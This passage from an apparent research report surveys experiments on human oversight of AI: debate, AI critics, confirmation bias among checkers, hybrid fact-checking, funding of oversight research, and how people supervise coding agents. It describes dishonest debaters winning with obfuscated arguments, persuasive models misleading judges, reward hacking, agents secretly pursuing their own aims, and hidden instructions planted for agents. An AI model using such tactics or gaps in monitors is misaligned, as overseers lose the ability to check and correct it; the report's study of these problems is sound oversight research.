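They also wanted realistic questions, and enough of them for reliable statistics, but doubted that one experiment could meet every criterion.

Irving and Askell built a debate game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The debaters can draw rectangles on the photograph and describe what is inside, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end, each debater can reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence they cannot lie about.

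Suppose the honest debater marks a dog's floppy ear, and the liar claims that part of it is a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that a cat's head would then have to be just beside it, where there is only brick. By making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller areas, the honest debater can narrow the disagreement until checking one pixel settles it.

The honest debater usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell did not treat this as a real result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly.

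Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who took part believed the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest expert noticing. They fixed this in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano continued this work at OpenAI and reported on it in 2020. People debated difficult questions, mainly in physics, while the researchers looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent them. The aim was to design the game, not to run a controlled experiment, so there was no baseline or success rate. Dishonest debaters could, for example, use a word in one sense and later claim to have meant something else. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier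 copy of the opponent that doesn't know what the opponent said later.

"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports no good remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion and neither side can tell where the mistake is.

Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from working out the answer another way, but doesn't know which step is false. If the judge has time to examine only one step, the honest debater has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and the liar wins. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because many true conclusions also take 100 steps to prove.

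Better judges would not solve this problem, since even a judge who assessed every step correctly would usually be fooled. The problem lies mainly in the rules of debate, which theorists have since tried to change. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate meant to reduce the problem, but they support it with mathematics rather than experiments with people.

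### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 used difficult multiple-choice questions about long stories, which the debaters had read but the judge had not.

Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at New York University published two of these experiments in 2022. People who knew the story wrote one argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges had only a short time to look at the story. The arguments did not make them more accurate, and neither did a second round in which the writers responded to each other. Judges did better when they saw passages from the story that a person had selected.

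The next experiment, again mostly from New York University, had longer debates and was more successful. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired debaters, including members of the university's debate team. The judge saw only the short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges were right after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

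More skilled debaters made debate work better and consultancy work worse. When judges went wrong in a consultancy, it was often because the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can reveal that evidence, which is a good reason to think debate might keep working as AI systems become more persuasive.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges who read the debates answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for a baseline without debates. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the consultants more persuasive.

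All these results are dated in one respect, because developers have since replaced the models that Khan's group used with much stronger ones. Much of the later research is about whether debate is useful for training AI, usually with another AI system as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for instance, evaluates debate mainly as a way to score answers for training rather than to help people. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. If such methods work, people will judge fewer debates, but someone will still have to check whether the AI judges are right.

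### Critics and assistants

An AI system can also help people judge answers without debating an opponent, by pointing out flaws in another system's work. William Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2022 by training language models to criticise summaries of texts. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws in summaries that someone had written to be misleading. But the models seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out.

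Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these false bugs than it did alone. However, Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. For a company that wants to catch as many bugs as possible, the human reviewers mainly helped by removing false alarms.

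In a 2022 sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues got a more encouraging result with non-experts and an ordinary chatbot. Participants who used the chatbot to answer exam questions and questions about long texts did better than people without it and better than the chatbot alone. Many said they had cross-examined it or asked it for particular facts, which suggested that even simple conversation could help people supervise a model with more knowledge than they had.

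### Confirmation bias

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from Anthropic and found a less flattering explanation. On the exam questions, participants who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. This strategy works well while people know things the AI does not, but it requires no skill at recognising bad arguments, and it will help less as models learn more.

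Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that most people know almost nothing about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The AI's answer was right for three of the four. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Before the discussion, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

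The participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the AI, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It did seem to help on the questions the AI had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Participants overcame the AI's wrong answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions won't work on an AI system whose mistakes are consistent.

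These participants may have needed more time and a source other than the AI. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to check.

People with the list of suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. Each had spent up to 16 hours on research, but they were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

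The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and someone who checks a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too. The bias persisted in a group whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

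Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, and two of them, at about 90% and 88%, did better than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are far too few to show that the AI's answers held the others back, but the result suggests that human overseers could answer questions independently and compare their answers with the AI's. Suppose one person researches each question without seeing the AI's answer and is right 73% of the time, while the AI is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of the answers they agree on will be right. The employer could send the rest to an expert. People who have already read the AI's answer are much less useful for this, because their mistakes are not independent of the AI's.

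### Debates with judges who already have opinions

Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These participants acted as judges, first deciding whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They then took part in three rounds of either debate between two copies of GPT-4o or consultancy with one copy, and answered again. The AI systems could cite reference material, and the judges could ask questions.

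| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All judges | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate was especially good at helping judges keep correct answers. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 9% of debates but 23% of consultancies. Debate's five-point advantage among sceptical judges could have been due to chance. Sceptical judges were also nearly as accurate as mainstream ones at the start, so their general beliefs cannot have misled them much about these claims. The experiment was therefore a fairly easy test of whether debate can overcome a strong false belief.

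*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers wrote statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments so that judges with a false general belief would find a false specific claim more plausible. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. About half of the judges began with the false general belief. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

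The study included 507 human judgments across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, which was not a significant change. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that this condition had only about 90 judges, and because there were two possible answers, a group that size could fairly easily score 57.6% by guessing. If the group started below 50% partly through bad luck, some of its improvement may also have been a return to normal. The consultancy result does not rule this out, because that group started at about 50%.

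Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges who had read a debate. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help. Among individuals, the quarter or so who were most confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so a company might seek another opinion when a judge's confidence is low. A weakness of the study is that the researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them.

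The AI judges in this experiment mostly did not benefit from the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading them and 79% afterward, a drop that could have been due to chance. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method they call hybridization, in which the AI judges the cases where its confidence is high and people judge only the rest. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters, so people seemed to have little to add.

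The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Replacing its verdicts on these sentences with the human majority's corrected about 30 more mistakes than it introduced and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

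They then tried to help people with the difficult sentences, even though the AI was worse at these than the people were. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, and a tenth worked without help. Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
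|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The improvement when the AI was wrong could be chance, but the quotations did no harm. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Automation bias had again cancelled out the benefit. Parrish's judges had also done better with selected passages than with arguments. In both experiments, AI or human helpers were more useful for finding evidence than for drawing conclusions from it.

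One group saw a simple debate, in which the fact-checker argued once for each verdict. Debate did not make raters rely too much on the AI, but it did not make them more accurate either. These raters had about twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it.

When the researchers collected more ratings made with the search results and quotations, the majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is one of the few realistic cases in which people and a more accurate AI system did better together than either did alone.

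Some of the gain may have come from practice, because people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, the average unassisted rater was right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, up from 75.1% at the beginning. By then, search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A company using this method would need to keep testing the threshold and the assistance as its raters and models improved.

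### Why the results conflict

Debate has helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. If the answer is in a story the judge has not read, each quotation tells the judge something new, and an honest debater can expose a misleading quotation by quoting the next sentence. But an advanced AI system may know more than the judge because it understands the subject better, and quotations can't give the judge that understanding. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers.

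The length of the debate and the judge's effort also seem to matter. Parrish's judges read one or two rounds of fixed arguments, while the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could question the debaters until they were ready to decide. That might explain why debate helped only in the later study, but the studies also differed in who the debaters were and how much of the story the judge could see. Jain's raters were online workers with many sentences to get through, so they had less reason to study a debate carefully than someone who was there to judge one.

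The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But consultants in experiments usually argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas people use AI systems because the systems are right much more than half the time.

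In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges reached the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. The average was 60%, ten points lower than for debate. Suppose an AI system gives 200 answers, of which 150 are right, as in Recchia's experiments. If judges responded to it exactly as they did to the consultant, and debate was equally accurate whichever side was right, the results would be as follows.

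| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 150 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 150 |
| Hear from one AI system | 126 of 150 | 19 of 50 | 145 |
| Hear a debate | 105 of 150 | 35 of 50 | 140 |

Debate now has the lowest accuracy of the three, although the judges are no worse than before. But judges catch almost twice as many wrong answers with debate as when they hear from one AI system, so a company worried about rare, disastrous mistakes might still prefer debate, even though the judges would also reject 45 good answers. In reality, people would probably defer more to an AI system they knew was usually right, so they would catch fewer than 19 of its mistakes.

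Recchia's first experiment fits this pattern, since arguments for both sides seemed to help only when the AI was wrong. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who only heard a modern AI system argue for its own best answer. But that baseline would be easy to beat if developers had trained the system to persuade people, as Wen and colleagues in effect did in their experiment.

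### Who paid for the experiments

AI companies did about half of this work. Irving, Askell, Barnes, Christiano, Saunders and McAleese were all at OpenAI, Anthropic ran the sandwiching experiment, and Google DeepMind ran the fact-checking study. The companies had the models and a direct interest in better ratings.

Public money paid for some of the university research. Michael and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the US National Science Foundation. Rahman and colleagues had support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and free use of AI models from OpenAI and the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to Bowman may also have paid for some of this research.

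Open Philanthropy funded Recchia's two experiments, so existential-risk philanthropy clearly paid for them. In the second, the 106 participants earned $840 each before bonuses, or about $89,000 in total, and the researchers also paid experts to prepare and check the questions. Carro and colleagues had less money, which came from a Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder Program. They paid for some of their use of Anthropic's models with credits they won at an AI safety event in Switzerland.

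## Who has paid for human-participant research on AI since 2023?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have joined philanthropists in paying for human-participant research on AI, which measures how people behave as well as what models can do. Much of this research is not about oversight.

Suppose researchers give programmers a coding assistant. To study oversight, they would plant known bugs in the assistant's programs and count how many the programmers approve. To study uplift, they would compare what the programmers can build with and without the assistant. To study influence, they would test whether talking to the assistant changes the programmers' opinions, or measure how much they come to depend on it. All three studies could use the same people and software, but only the oversight study would measure how many bugs the programmers miss.

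### The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the clearest public invitation to study human overseers. Geoffrey Irving, now its chief scientist, called for experiments on debate judges in the 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. AISI says that article inspired many of the questions in its cognitive science agenda.

The agenda begins with systematic error by raters. AISI assumes that an AI system's outputs are in fact good or bad, but that the system knows more about the task than its raters. The raters may have help from other AI systems that also know less than it does. AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, or choosing rules that lead to good results even though the people following them are fallible. It compares the problem to representative democracy, where voters supervise politicians who usually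 know more about legislation than they do.

Some of AISI's questions are about how raters should spend their effort. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly. A rater needs no extra time to judge a program that obviously crashes, and another ten minutes may be wasted on one far beyond the rater's understanding. The time is best spent on programs in between, where more thought could change the verdict. AISI wants to know whether people can learn to divide their time this way when they judge AI outputs.

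AISI also asks whether raters do better if they can question the AI system, and which questions work best. A rater checking the program that merges customer lists would learn more by asking the system how the program handles a missing email address than by asking how confident the system is. People can sometimes judge an expert by tone or confidence without understanding the subject, and AISI asks whether AI systems show similar signals. RLHF can make an AI system's tone misleading, but AISI suggests researchers might find better signals inside the model.

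The next part of the agenda covers testing scalable oversight methods with human participants, who can stand in for AI systems that are not yet capable enough. AISI wants to start with small trials to improve the design of later experiments. It also wants to know whether cross-examination helps. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to debate, but later debate experiments left it out. Researchers can restore a saved copy of an AI debater from earlier in a debate, but they can't return a person to an earlier state, so they would need a substitute for the copy when the debaters are human.

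AISI lists two other gaps. Nobody had tested the new form of debate that Irving helped devise in 2025, and AISI proposes testing it with people. AISI also knew of no experiments on whether small changes to what a judge reads cause large changes in the verdict. If rewording one sentence often reversed a judge's decision, a method that combined many such decisions would be unreliable, even if each judge was usually right.

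The last part covers human auditing of AI systems that might be working against their developers. AISI is looking for cheap, effective auditing procedures and wants trials of whether AI tools help auditors or create new risks. It also asks how to keep auditors attentive, and how they can work when some of the material is too sensitive for them to read. A study of how shift length affects the errors reviewers miss would have suited this agenda much better than it would have suited Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals.

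### The Alignment Project's funding

AISI offered money for this work through the Alignment Project. The UK government announced the fund of more than £15 million on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and chose 60, or at most 7.5% of the applications.

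OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the new money, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI gives the sum as $7.5 million, and at that exchange rate the whole fund is worth about $36 million. This is three times what Transformer estimates Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the fund's relative size, because some of its grants last two years.

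The £27 million is the size of the fund, and the 60 grants may total less. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as available for research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described all of it as awarded in the first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

The other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, British research agencies, Microsoft, Anthropic, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving is not listed as a backer.

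One reason OpenAI gave for its gift was a division of labour in which companies do the alignment research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. Studies of human judges depend more on participants, time and experimental skill, so they seem well suited to outside researchers, although OpenAI did not draw this conclusion.

Applicants could propose a study of human judges, but it would compete with many other kinds of research. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists eleven research priorities, including cryptography, game theory, interpretability and cognitive science. UK AISI says in *Our priority research areas* that it ordered them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and that the level of detail does not indicate their importance.

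The fund's seven advisers also had varied interests. Marcelo Mattar is the only one UK AISI lists as a professor of psychology. He expects cognitive science to guide AI design by explaining human intelligence, and to help people anticipate how AI will change their thinking. Two others, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, emphasised provable guarantees. Such proofs usually have to assume something about the human judge. Experiments could test those assumptions, but mathematicians can make progress without running any.

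### The projects it chose

The institutions involved have publicised at least ten of the 60 projects without mentioning any experiment on how well people judge AI outputs.

The AI Security Institute gives three projects as examples. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, but the announcement mentions no plan to test how well people do this. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including how a system adapts to its users' preferences. Researchers at Stanford are trying to make AI training more predictable.

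Stanford's management science and engineering department describes two more projects. One is a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system. The other is about what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, and it comes closest to studying raters. Its results could affect what developers ask raters to do, but the description covers the data, not the raters' mistakes.

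The ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany announced two years of UK government funding for five full-time researchers to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them (*ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, 2026).

The remaining four projects are Canadian. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes work on game theory, correcting models after release, using simulated physics data to study how AI learns, and rare failures. Each project receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year.

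The Canadian project on rare failures is close to human factors in subject but not in method. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, plans to estimate how often a language model fails when the failures are too rare for ordinary tests to detect. A human factors researcher would ask whether the person watching the model notices these failures.

These ten projects are not a fair sample, because institutions publicise the work they expect to interest readers. Even a random sample of ten would be weak evidence, because if six of the 60 projects studied human judges, the sample would miss all six about 32% of the time. The AI Security Institute says the 60 projects include cognitive science, so some of the others may well be experiments on raters.

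Researchers who missed the first round may not get another chance soon. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, and in March the institute still expected to reopen applications. By August, applications were closed, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Operators and clinicians

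The UK's AI Security Institute had already funded some research closer to traditional human factors, though as part of a programme to make society resilient to AI. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications. Each received up to £200,000, so the programme cost at most £4 million.

One project, Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight, is about the use of language models in medicine. The programme also includes work on how automation affects operators' skills, one of Bainbridge's main concerns in 1983. Other grants went to a British government laboratory studying AI in hazardous industries and to researchers at Ulster University studying AI agents in judicial decisions.

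An employer who relies on people to check AI could learn from any of these projects, but their titles do not show whether the researchers will measure how often people catch the AI's mistakes. A project on clinical oversight might measure this, or it might produce software for recording what the AI did.

How a funder classifies this research also matters. Human factors researchers could fit more easily into a programme about hospitals, workplaces and heavy industry than into one about AI alignment. A doctor checking a language model's report has much the same problem as an engineer checking a coding agent's commands, but findings from the hospital may not reach the people designing oversight for the coding agent, even if the same institute paid for both studies.

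UK AISI's *Grants* also describes a Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The fund was mainly for security problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse of AI, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

### Experiments on persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs its own experiments on people, and some of the best known are about persuasion. In a study AISI published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people talk with language models about political issues and measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Training models to be persuasive and giving them better instructions both increased the effect, but these methods also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

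In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released a preprint from the institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the study, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are useful evidence because people who tell an experimenter they have changed their minds may only be being polite.

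These results matter for any plan to have people judge AI systems' arguments, because a judge who hears from one AI system may be facing a better persuader than any human expert they have met. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges became less accurate, on average, after hearing from a single AI consultant, but not after a debate.

A persuasion experiment does not measure oversight. Someone who changes their mind about a tax policy has not necessarily made a mistake, since the question may have no correct answer. To study overseers, researchers have to use questions with known answers and count switches to correct answers separately from switches to incorrect ones.

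The institute could adapt its methods to do this, since it already knows how to recruit very large numbers of people and have them talk to AI systems under controlled conditions. Adapting them may be harder than replacing political questions with factual ones, because checking a program or an agent's logs takes longer than a political conversation and requires more skill.

### Uplift trials

Existential-risk funders became interested in uplift for a different reason. They wanted to know how dangerous or economically important language models were. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for studying the real-world impacts of systems built from these models. Its suggestions included randomised trials of whether access to such systems makes people more productive at real tasks, as well as surveys and interviews with users. It was thus directly inviting human-participant research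 more than a year before the request that listed the reward hacking of human oversight.

Randomised trials are valuable here because a model can do well on a written test without being much help to someone doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out procedures that someone could misuse. Its 153 participants worked in a physical laboratory.

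In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main comparison in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterward.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
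|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row was the main comparison, and the difference was not significant. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, even a doubling of the completion rate would probably not have been statistically significant.

The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, in growing cells, fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also analyzed the tasks together and estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

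The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about smaller benefits, and it provides little evidence about the considerably more capable models of late 2026.

Uplift trials also depend on how people use the system, which HCI researchers study. Two novices with the same chatbot may get very different results if one describes what went wrong and the other asks only for general instructions. Giving participants an hour of training or a better interface could change the measured uplift without any change to the model.

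Experimenters therefore need to record how people used the AI, as well as whether they finished the task. If 30% of participants with a chatbot succeed, the other 70% may have received bad advice, misunderstood good advice, or lacked the manual skill the task required. A company that wants to predict the effect of its next model needs to know why they failed, because a more accurate model will help with bad advice but perhaps not with the other two problems.

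The same records could make an uplift trial useful for oversight research. If experts marked each piece of advice as right or wrong, and the researchers noted whether the participant followed it, the trial would also measure appropriate reliance. This would add cost, but much less than running a second trial with another 153 people. Uplift researchers usually have little reason to do it, since they mainly want to know how much the AI changes what people can accomplish.

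### Industry's safety fund

Some of the new money came from the AI industry through the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content.

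Research on agents or synthetic content could involve human participants, for instance to measure whether people recognise a fake video. But the announced projects include an automated monitor from Apollo Research, meant to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and a system from the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats. Somebody will have to decide what to do when Apollo's monitor raises an alarm, and tests of the monitor's accuracy would not measure how often that person decides correctly.

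### The share that went to overseers

Research on human overseers probably received only a small share of the new money, though public grant descriptions are not detailed enough to show how small. As a rough illustration, if the Alignment Project had divided its £27 million equally among its eleven research priorities, cognitive science would have received about £2.5 million ($3.3 million), a little more than Open Philanthropy gave Ought.

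If the four projects on medicine, operators' skills, hazardous industries and judicial decisions also each received the maximum of £200,000 and spent all of it on studying overseers, they would add £800,000. The total would then be about £3.3 million, or roughly a tenth of the £31 million in the two programmes. There is no evidence that the Alignment Project divided its money equally. Judging by the ten publicised projects, the real figure could be much lower, though a few large grants to experiments on raters could make it higher.

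This estimate excludes what AI companies spend on their own experiments. For example, Google DeepMind's study of hybridization was directly about human oversight, but its cost would not appear in grant announcements.

Growth may also show up in recent papers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) extends the hybridization study beyond fact-checking to tasks closer to an overseer's job. Its human-rated datasets include 800 items about values, 464 about deception, and 106 from a test of AI agents. This is progress, although the agent tasks, which most resemble an auditor's work, are the smallest of these three sets.

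*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its authors know of no literature on how to extend human oversight to the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research produces, and no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production. Companies may have kept such work private, and hybridization at least partly addresses the problem of volume. But more than a year after AISI invited research on human auditing, the paper's authors had not yet seen any that met their need.

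## How well do people supervise AI agents at work?

Companies have started using AI agents without waiting for better ways to oversee them. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and most of the evidence on how people supervise agents also comes from programming.

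### Four forms of supervision

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. An employee could supervise it in four ways:

- **Permission prompts.** The agent stops before each action, or each risky one, and the employee allows or refuses it.
- **Plan approval.** The employee reads the agent's list of steps, and perhaps edits it, before the work starts.
- **Monitoring.** The agent works without asking, and the employee watches and can interrupt or take over.
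- **Review of finished work.** The employee compares the old and new records before the shop uses them.

Reviewing an agent's plan and approving its individual actions catch different mistakes. An employee who reads the plan may notice that the agent intends to delete the old records before checking the copy, but can't tell from the plan whether the agent will carry out a sensible step badly. A permission prompt lets the employee stop a dangerous command, but there may be hundreds of prompts, each with little context.

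*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the form of supervision to the action. Payments, deletions, passwords and messages to outsiders each need an explicit rule, and high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval.

### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before every action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

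Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether people stepped in at the right moments. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also differ from new ones in more than experience, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

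People were less involved when agents worked on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's business customers and other outside developers, a person had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic made these estimates with its own model, which sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. However, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

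Other evidence suggests that many people do not watch agents closely. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports in *the human in the loop illusion* that people approve 93% of AI agents' permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. An employer needs to know how many of the harmful requests people approve, and can't learn that from a record of clicks.

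Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since customers buy agents to save time. But the software developer Simon Willison also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He prefers Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow each action. He notes, however, that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries most about attackers who hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

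### Experiments with known errors

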